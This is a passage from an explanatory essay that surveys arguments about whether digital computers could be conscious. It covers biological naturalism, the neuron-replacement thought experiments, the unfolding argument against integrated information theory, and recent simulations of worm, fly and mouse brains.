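The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote both Barrett's critique of IIT and Chandaria's report, connects consciousness with staying alive. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate and blood sugar, so that it can keep them within safe limits. We experience these predictions as feelings such as hunger, pain or fear. Seth thinks that all other conscious experience grows out of this regulation.

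A program could simulate hunger by storing a number for blood sugar, letting it fall, and making a simulated person look for food. If the number reaches zero, the simulated person starves but the computer keeps running. Michael Bennett and colleagues argue that information can't feel good or bad to a system unless the system itself can cease to exist.

Seth's biological naturalism has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, living tissue matters because it can carry out the right functions, so another material that could carry them out might also support consciousness. In the stronger form, the functions need biological mechanisms as well. The biologist Nick Lane's work suggests one possible mechanism. Cells keep a difference of about 150 millivolts across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, which is a field of 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, this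 field weakens, and thousands of proteins in the membrane change shape. Lane thinks feeling may have begun with such physical changes.

Being alive is not sufficient for a person to be conscious at a given moment, since a patient under general anaesthesia is still alive. But it might be necessary. The fact that everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive is weak evidence for this, because until recently nothing else could even seem to have a mind. Chandaria and colleagues report the functionalist's answer that self-maintenance may only be how consciousness happened to evolve. Similarly, birds' wings evolved with feathers, but aeroplanes fly without them.

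It is also unclear how much self-maintenance a machine would need to be conscious. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but it doesn't rebuild its own parts as a cell does. Campero and colleagues say Seth's view requires regulation at every level of an organism, so a digital computer wouldn't meet the requirement just by controlling a robot that needs fuel.

### The role and the meat

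Ned Block asked in 2025 whether consciousness might depend on the mechanisms in our brains as well as on what those mechanisms do. Pain's role, for example, includes being caused by injuries and making us cry out and protect the injured part. In humans, a particular kind of electrical and chemical activity in the brain fills that role. A simulation could copy the role without the activity. The "meat hypothesis" is Block's name for the idea that the activity itself is necessary for consciousness.

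Studying humans can't easily settle whether the role or the mechanism matters more for consciousness, because in us the two always occur together. This is like testing which of two drugs works when every patient has taken both. Block points out that our choice affects which other beings seem conscious. Sophisticated computers are better candidates than simple animals if the role matters more, but worse candidates if the mechanism does.

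Chandaria and colleagues report Block's suggestion, based on the evolution of nervous systems, that consciousness may require both electrical and chemical signals. Recent research suggests that comb jellies, which are transparent sea creatures, belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree. During at least one stage of life, their nervous systems are entirely electrical, except where they meet the surroundings. In most other animals with nervous systems, electrical signals travel along neurons and chemicals carry messages between them. Block's reasoning is that purely electrical systems haven't led to animals that are strong candidates for consciousness.

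The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that the chemistry might be special because waves of charged atoms in the fluid around neurons help to coordinate activity across the brain, which might help to unify experience. Block doesn't think the particular atoms matter, and leaves open whether an artificial device could use the same mechanism.

The comb jellies provide only slight support. They are a single branch of the family tree and differ from other animals in many ways besides their synapses. We also judge whether an animal is a good candidate for consciousness largely by its behaviour and abilities. Chemical synapses may have made complex behaviour easier to evolve, in which case they would matter because of what they do. But Block seems right about the more modest point that finding a computation alongside consciousness in humans doesn't show that the computation would be enough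 without the mechanism.

### Computation that depends on its material

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) agree with functionalists that consciousness may depend on computation, but they think that brains compute in a way that digital computers don't. Chandaria and colleagues summarise the two differences that Milinkovic and Aru describe. In a brain, processes at scales from single ion channels to rhythms across the entire brain affect one another so strongly that changing one changes the whole computation. Brains also compute with continuously varying quantities, such as electric fields and ion concentrations, as well as with the separate pulses that neurons send.

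Engineers design digital computers to keep the levels of software and hardware separate, so that the same program can run on different chips. Milinkovic and Aru argue that a brain has no separate program that could run on something else, because its physical organisation is itself the algorithm. They link this to metabolism, since a brain has to save energy at every level. They think artificial hardware might also be conscious if it combined levels in the same way.

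The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a similar point about individual neurons. A neuron responds to many different chemicals, its responses depend on its history, and it constantly alters its own connections. Cao argues that anything able to do all this would have to share many of a neuron's material properties. If so, only a limited range of materials could fill the neuron's role, and role and mechanism are less clearly distinct than Block's question suggests. This would also be a problem for thought experiments about replacing neurons.

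These arguments show that a brain simulation may need far more detail than a list of which neurons fire, but they don't rule out a digital computer including that detail. A program can follow ion channels and brain rhythms together, and it needs only enough digits for continuous quantities to capture differences larger than the noise. Campero and colleagues accordingly list biological complexity as a reason to doubt that digital computers will soon be conscious, not as proof that they can't be. Aru also co-wrote that paper.

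To reach position B, Milinkovic and Aru must also claim that the levels have to affect one another physically in the hardware, and that calculating these effects isn't enough. This is close to IIT's claim about causal structure, and to Beisbart's doubts about whether the parts of a computer interact as the simulated parts do. Studying brains can establish how closely the levels interact, but it can't show by itself that experience needs the physical interaction.

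### What has the structure?

An older argument doesn't depend on any detail of the brain. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. Physicists describe an electron's mass by how it resists being pushed and how it attracts other things, and its charge by how it affects other charges. This resembles describing a chess bishop entirely by its moves, without saying whether it is made of wood or ivory. The argument continues as follows:

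1. Physics describes how things are related to one another and how they behave.
2. Something must stand in these relations and behave in these ways, so matter also has an intrinsic nature, which physics leaves out.
3. We know our own experiences directly, and not only through their relations to other things.
4. So experience might be, or come from, the intrinsic nature of the matter in our brains.

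A simulation copies a system's structure. If experience belongs to the thing that has the structure, rather than to the structure itself, a computer could calculate everything in a physical description of a brain without having the brain's experience.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that we learn little from structure alone. We can define "before" for any three people so that Ann is "before" Ben, Ben is "before" Carla, and Carla is "before" Ann. They then have the structure of a traffic light's cycle. With enough objects, anyone can do this for any structure, much as Putnam did with the states of a rock. Russell accepted Newman's criticism that if we learned from physics only that the world has a certain structure, we would know little more than how many things there are.

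Newman's result helps the argument from intrinsic nature because it suggests that the world must contain more than abstract structure. But the extra ingredient could be causation, which Chalmers and the supporters of IIT rely on. Albantakis and colleagues think a complete account of causes and effects would leave no need for intrinsic properties.

Even if matter does have a hidden nature, the argument gives no reason to think that neurons have the right one and silicon doesn't. Physics doesn't describe the hidden nature of either, and both are made of the same kinds of electrons, protons and neutrons. A carbon atom has 6 protons and a silicon atom has 14, but nothing suggests that experience depends on that number. Campero and colleagues mention a possible theory on which only carbon has the right intrinsic nature. They add that people who favour biology usually have more practical reasons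 for preferring carbon, such as its stronger chemical bonds. Silicon also forms a solid when it combines with oxygen, so a silicon creature couldn't breathe it out as a gas, as we do with carbon dioxide.

A defender could say that the particles in chips and brains both have the right nature, but only those in a brain combine into a single mind. That may be true, but the difference between chips and brains would then lie in how their particles are arranged. The defender would need a theory of which arrangements produce a mind, and the candidates include the causal structures, fields and living processes that other theories already propose.

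## Would a brain's behaviour change if the missing property were removed?

People talk about their experiences, so whatever consciousness depends on should help explain what they say. This is a problem for every property that computers supposedly lack, whether it is an electromagnetic field, a pattern of causes or a quantum collapse due to gravity.

Suppose a program can calculate the property's effects. The robot described earlier, which a brain simulation controls, will then say "I am conscious". If the simulation lacks the property and therefore has no experiences, the robot is wrong. Yet it says this for the same functional reasons we do, because every step that leads a brain to say it has a matching step in the simulation. The property then seems to play no part in explaining why we say it either.

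If no program can calculate the property's effects, brains should sometimes do things that every computable model gets wrong, and neuroscientists could look for such failures.

Campero and colleagues divide objections to digital consciousness similarly. They class a noncomputable ability as something missing from a computer's mapping of inputs to outputs, and fields, causal structure and quantum properties as part of the underlying physical organisation.

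Even a computable property has effects in a brain. In McFadden's theory, the electromagnetic field pushes on neurons, so removing it without replacing it could change what a person does. But if tiny devices calculated the same pushes and applied them to the neurons, the person would behave as before. Similarly, a steel copy of a brass key opens the same lock, so the fact that the original is brass doesn't explain why it opened the door, even though the brass did the pushing. The field's effects might likewise help to explain what we say, even if the fact that the field is conscious explains nothing. Penrose's noncomputable collapse is different, because no device made of ordinary chips could calculate what to put in its place.

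### One neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses this kind of replacement to argue that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the way red looks, are organisational invariants. The description of a brain's organisation has to be detailed enough to determine everything the brain would do, which probably means describing individual neurons.

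His first argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot has the same organisation as you, but has silicon chips instead of neurons and experiences nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn your brain into a copy of Robot's one neuron at a time. The first chip converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, calculates the response and converts it back. Once the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can communicate digitally.
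3. Each chip responds exactly as the neuron did, so your organisation and behaviour never change.
4. Your experience must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
5. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law works like that.
6. If it faded, somebody partway through would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, although he was conscious and thinking clearly.
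7. That is very implausible, so your experience does not fade, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers calls the person in step 6 Joe and puts him at a noisy basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only pale pink and a slight twinge. He still reasons as well as you do. This makes him different from people falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with their experience, and from some patients with brain damage, who insist that they can see although they are blind and whose reasoning is impaired.

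Chalmers offers this as an argument about what is plausible given the laws of nature, and he accepts that a Joe is logically possible. Step 7 is the most doubtful. Anyone who thinks Robot has no experiences already believes that a brain made of chips can produce praise for bright colours without experiencing them. It would not be very surprising if a brain with half as many chips were half wrong about its experiences. Chalmers answers that Robot has no conscious subject who could be mistaken, whereas Joe is a rational, conscious being. He says such beings are generally right about their experiences, but the evidence for this comes from people without chips in their brains.

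In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen questions whether experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole, Joe's experience could go from complete to absent without becoming paler and paler. It could pass through a stage at which he is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, much as there is no definite moment when a child becomes an adult.

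### The voice that says "I see a red object"

Searle gave a more frightening description of the same imagined operation. As the chips replace more of your brain, your visual experience shrinks. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly saying that you see a red object. In the end you experience nothing, and nobody else has noticed any difference.

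In this version you judge your experience correctly but have lost control of your voice. Chalmers replies that nothing in your brain could be the horrified thoughts or the silent attempt to cry out, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything happening in the brain. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done before the operation, when you were thinking about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are producing the horror.

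The reply is hard to reject, especially for Searle, who thinks that brain processes cause all our thoughts. He would do better to say that you lose your sight without having any thoughts about it, which would make you like Joe.

Searle also considered that the chips might leave you paralysed or otherwise damage your abilities. Chalmers sets this case aside because the chips would not have preserved your brain's organisation. But if position C is right and neurons do something that no program can calculate, chips can't replace them, and your behaviour should eventually change. Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't apply in that case, since there would be no silicon copy with the same organisation, though he sees little evidence that neurons are uncomputable.

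### Red, blue, red

The switch between a neural circuit and a silicon one, described earlier, belongs to Chalmers's second argument, which he considers stronger. It is also meant to rule out a silicon brain that has experiences different from ours:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you would see blue where you see red.
2. Divide the replacement of your neurons into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So two neighbouring versions of you differ in only a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
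3. Surgeons take the silicon circuit that makes the difference between these two versions and install it in the first as a backup, with a switch.
4. Flipping the switch makes the first version almost the same as the second, so the apple on the desk changes from red to blue. Flipping it again changes the apple back.
5. Your organisation stays the same throughout, so you notice nothing, although you are staring at the apple.

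Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He replaces only a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with. He adds that the molecules in our brains change all the time. If a change could alter our experiences without affecting our functions, the colours we experience might be changing right now without our noticing.

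A critic could answer that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind is nothing like replacing a living cell with silicon. This distinction isn't arbitrary for someone who thinks consciousness depends on metabolism or on fields. Still, it is uncomfortable to accept that a person could fail to notice such a change.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let’s Dance!*, accuse Chalmers of an equivocation. It is easy to see how one could arise, because "noticing" can mean forming a judgement that affects what one does next, or it can mean that the change itself feels like something. The sameness of organisation rules out only the first directly. A person who went from red to blue, with memories that now presented the apple as having always been blue, might not feel any change either.

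Chalmers lists exceptions to the argument. It doesn't exclude very slight differences in shade, or changes at the edge of vision that nobody attends to. It also can't exclude a difference due to speed, because a circuit that runs much more slowly than the rest of the brain can't simply be plugged into it.

Chalmers suggests that scientists could in principle install such a switch in his head. He predicts that he would report a constant red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the chips would produce that report whether or not the colour had changed, so his opponents predict it too, and it can't favour either side.

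### What a substitute neuron would have to do

Both arguments depend on a chip that does everything a neuron does, so Rosa Cao's point that few materials could do a neuron's job applies here too. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, she describes brain signals other than the electrical pulses that travel along neurons. Nitric oxide, for instance, a gas, spreads through tissue and affects cells without a synapse. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries messages between them. Cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response.

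Cao compares building a duplicate brain from other materials to making a working brain that is green. Colour has no function in a brain, but probably no combination of green materials could do everything brain tissue does, so a green duplicate is still impossible.

An engineer might try to give each chip a computer model of the cell, along with tiny tanks and valves for the chemicals. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A substitute also has to respond on time and fit into the available space. Together, these constraints could make the substitute physically impossible, even though a Turing machine with unlimited time could do the calculation. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, describes giving up the replacement argument, which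 used to be a major reason for his concern about digital consciousness.

Simple substitutes for neurons can already do simple jobs. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living nerve cells from a circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The cells had lost their normal rhythm, and adding the electronic neuron restored it. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities like this under restricted conditions. Reproducing everything a neuron contributes to a whole mind is harder.

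Cao's objection is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation always brings the same experience. As Mogensen notes, that principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can have a brain's organisation. Chalmers replies to practical worries by saying that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems. He may be right, but the conclusion about computers requires it to be possible between a brain and a computer, and if Cao is right, the chip in the thought experiment couldn't exist.

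### A brain without loops

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) are willing to accept that experience could disappear without any change in behaviour, which Chalmers finds incredible. They could agree that experience survives if every chip physically affects the others as the neurons did. But Chalmers continues the series until a single clerk does everything by updating written records, like the demon with its slips of paper, and he thinks your experiences would survive even that. According to IIT, such a clerk breaks up the causal structure just as a computer's processor does, so your experience could disappear.

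Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The unfolding argument* that this makes IIT either false or unscientific. They argue the same about every other theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure, such as recurrent processing theory, according to which consciousness requires signals to travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

The argument depends on a way of removing loops from a network. Take a lamp with one button. Let x be 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and let u be 1 if somebody presses the button during a given second. Each press switches the lamp from on to off or back, so an exclusive-or gate, written ⊕, gives its next state as x ⊕ u. One gate is enough if its output returns as an input for the next second. But three separate gates can do the same job for three seconds:

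x₁ = x₀ ⊕ u₁, x₂ = x₁ ⊕ u₂, x₃ = x₂ ⊕ u₃.

Each gate passes its result to the next and no signal returns, so the row of gates is feedforward, meaning that it has no feedback. Suppose that a model of a brain has 10¹¹ neurons and updates them every millisecond. Unfolding an hour of its activity in the same way would take 3.6 million copies of the model, one for each millisecond, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ artificial neurons. Nobody could build this network, but like the table of answers, it would give the same responses as the original for that hour.

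Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, set out the premises of the argument before criticising them. In simpler terms, they are:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements, which researchers interpret with the help of what people report.
2. Every network with feedback has a feedforward twin with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the twins apart without looking inside them.
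4. Looking inside can't show which twin is conscious, because researchers don't yet know which features of a brain matter.

If a causal structure theory allows that the feedforward twin is conscious, it is wrong about what consciousness requires. If it implies that the twin is not conscious, no experiment can support that conclusion. A later version of the argument replaces the twin with a robot controlled by an ordinary computer that simulates a person's brain.

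The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a published defence of IIT, reports that the defenders think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being. We each know that we are conscious and can study how our own brains work, but we have no such starting point for a feedforward machine.

Usher and colleagues add that the argument would also rule out most functionalist views. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as the two sorting methods mentioned earlier put a list into the same order. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, no experiment could support the view that consciousness depends on the algorithm. That would leave only behaviourism, which treats a mind as just a set of tendencies to behave. Usher and colleagues propose testing theories on humans first, using brain recordings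 and people's own experience as well as behaviour.

This seems a better policy than excluding the theories in advance. Astronomers accept claims about the centre of the Sun because theories tested elsewhere imply them. If IIT correctly predicted what thousands of people would and wouldn't report seeing, its claims about other systems would deserve some trust too. But they would deserve less trust for systems less like us, such as a machine containing 3.6 million copies of a brain.

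Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if the twins say the same things while only one has experiences, IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. Our reports of experience would then be untrustworthy, yet IIT starts from what experience seems to be like.

A supporter of IIT can answer that feedback produces our reports in human brains. Any system small enough to fit inside a skull and talk as we do probably needs feedback, so our reports could be a reliable sign of it even though a gigantic machine without feedback could produce the same reports. This explains why our reports and the causal structure occur together, but not why the structure should feel like anything, and we would say the same words if it didn't.

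Chalmers faces part of this problem too. He leaves open whether experience is something beyond functional organisation, connected to it by a law of nature. If it is, the organisation would produce our words and the experience would play no part. His view still has the advantage that no other system with our organisation could sincerely describe an experience and be wrong in the way Joe is.

### Chips built to follow the rules

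Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, assume that consciousness affects what happens. They call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time differently from what a theory without consciousness would predict. For example, a heavy box in the boot is dynamically relevant to how a car moves, but the colour of the seats is not.

An electrical circuit provides a more exact example. When a capacitor discharges through a resistor, its voltage after time t is

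V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC),

where V₀ is the starting voltage, R the resistance and C the capacitance. If RC is 1 second, 37% of the voltage is left after a second. If the resistor warms up and its resistance rises by 10%, 40% is left. Temperature is dynamically relevant to the circuit, but the colour of the resistor's coating isn't.

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Engineers check a chip's design before manufacture and test the finished product, to make sure that it follows the specified computation. The design prevents or suppresses anything that would cause a departure.
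2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, its consciousness causes such a departure.
3. AI systems run on these chips.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

When a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory, error correction can flip it back. It would do the same if consciousness had flipped the bit.

Consciousness might instead shift a few electrons without changing any bits. Kleiner and Ludwig rule this out by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. A chip that carried out the same computation without the shifted electrons would then be conscious too. But its consciousness would make no difference to its physics, which contradicts dynamical relevance.

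People who think consciousness depends on the hardware will reject that assumption. On their view, a chip might be conscious, and its consciousness might even move electrons, but it couldn't affect the computer's output. Kleiner and Ludwig draw a similar conclusion from their theorem: if an AI system says it is conscious, this can't be because it is conscious.

They consider several ways in which consciousness might escape the engineers' control. Manufacturing checks are imperfect, but the remaining errors are probably random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. If a chip used random numbers, consciousness could influence individual results but not their probabilities. Quantum computers might leave more room for consciousness to have an effect if it is connected with measurement. The theorem doesn't apply to brains, because no engineer has checked that neurons follow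 a specification.

Kleiner and Ludwig argue that consciousness is plausibly dynamically relevant, though they don't claim to have shown it. If it weren't, they argue, researchers couldn't learn anything about a person's experiences from her reports or brain recordings. But something can affect what happens without causing a departure from physics. A heart affects where blood goes, but a physicist who correctly calculated the movements of all its atoms would already have included that effect. If consciousness is a process in the brain, its effects could likewise be part of what ordinary physics predicts.

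Their definition requires more than this. They assume that theories at different levels agree with one another, so a departure from neuroscience is also a departure from the underlying quantum theory. The theorem therefore applies to people who think consciousness adds something to known physics, such as Penrose and some dualists. A functionalist can accept the theorem and deny its main assumption. Experiments would have to determine whether living brains depart from known physics.

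### What simulated worms, flies and mice can show

The roundworm *C. elegans* seems well suited to this question because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped its wiring. In an experiment published in 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring alone predicted, partly because some neurons release chemicals that travel outside the synapses, along paths that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

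Simulations of fruit flies have done better on some tasks. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues described a model of a fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, in which every neuron adds up incoming signals by the same simple rule. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, the simulation identified neurons that real flies use to start feeding. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions they compared with experiments were correct. But most of these predictions were about which neurons matter for a response, not about every neuron's activity from moment to moment.

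The largest simulations of the mouse brain are not the most accurate ones. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of the mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This showed that a computer could handle a model of that size, but not that the simulated activity matched a mouse's.

Also in 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a neural network trained on recordings of brain activity in mice watching videos. It could predict how the visual cortex would respond to new videos and to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as moving dots. The network does not copy the cortex's wiring, so it tests whether a computer can predict the responses but not whether anyone understands the mechanism behind them.

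Computer predictions of brain activity are still far from perfect. In a 2023 competition to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex, the winning program's predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 (1 would be perfect) with the responses to a single showing of a video. The correlation was above 0.5 when the organisers averaged responses over several showings.

The improvement from averaging shows that part of the mismatch comes from variation between showings. A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same video, partly at random and partly because the mouse's alertness varies. If such differences caused three-quarters of the variance in a neuron's responses, a model with no information about them would have a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5 with single responses, even if it correctly predicted the average response to every video.

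A model can also fail because it leaves out detail, as the three-state model of the traffic light did when frost made the switch stick. *Is the mind a program?*, an online essay, makes the same point about brains, saying that a simulation of only the firing of neurons can work only if earlier firing is enough to determine later firing, without the underlying chemistry. The worm's wiring diagram leaves out some of that chemistry, but nothing about the missing chemical signals suggests that a computer couldn't include them.

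A successful simulation of a fly would not refute Penrose either, because he could say that the noncomputable process has a noticeable effect only in larger brains. A stronger test would use a small piece of living tissue whose inputs the experimenters controlled. They would keep adding physical detail to their model of the tissue and check whether its errors shrank to the level of the noise. If the errors stayed much larger than the noise and followed a pattern, that would suggest that something was missing from the physics.

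Even that would not show that the missing physics was uncomputable. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Adding more detail about the known planets did not remove the error. Einstein removed it in 1915 when he calculated the orbit with a different theory.
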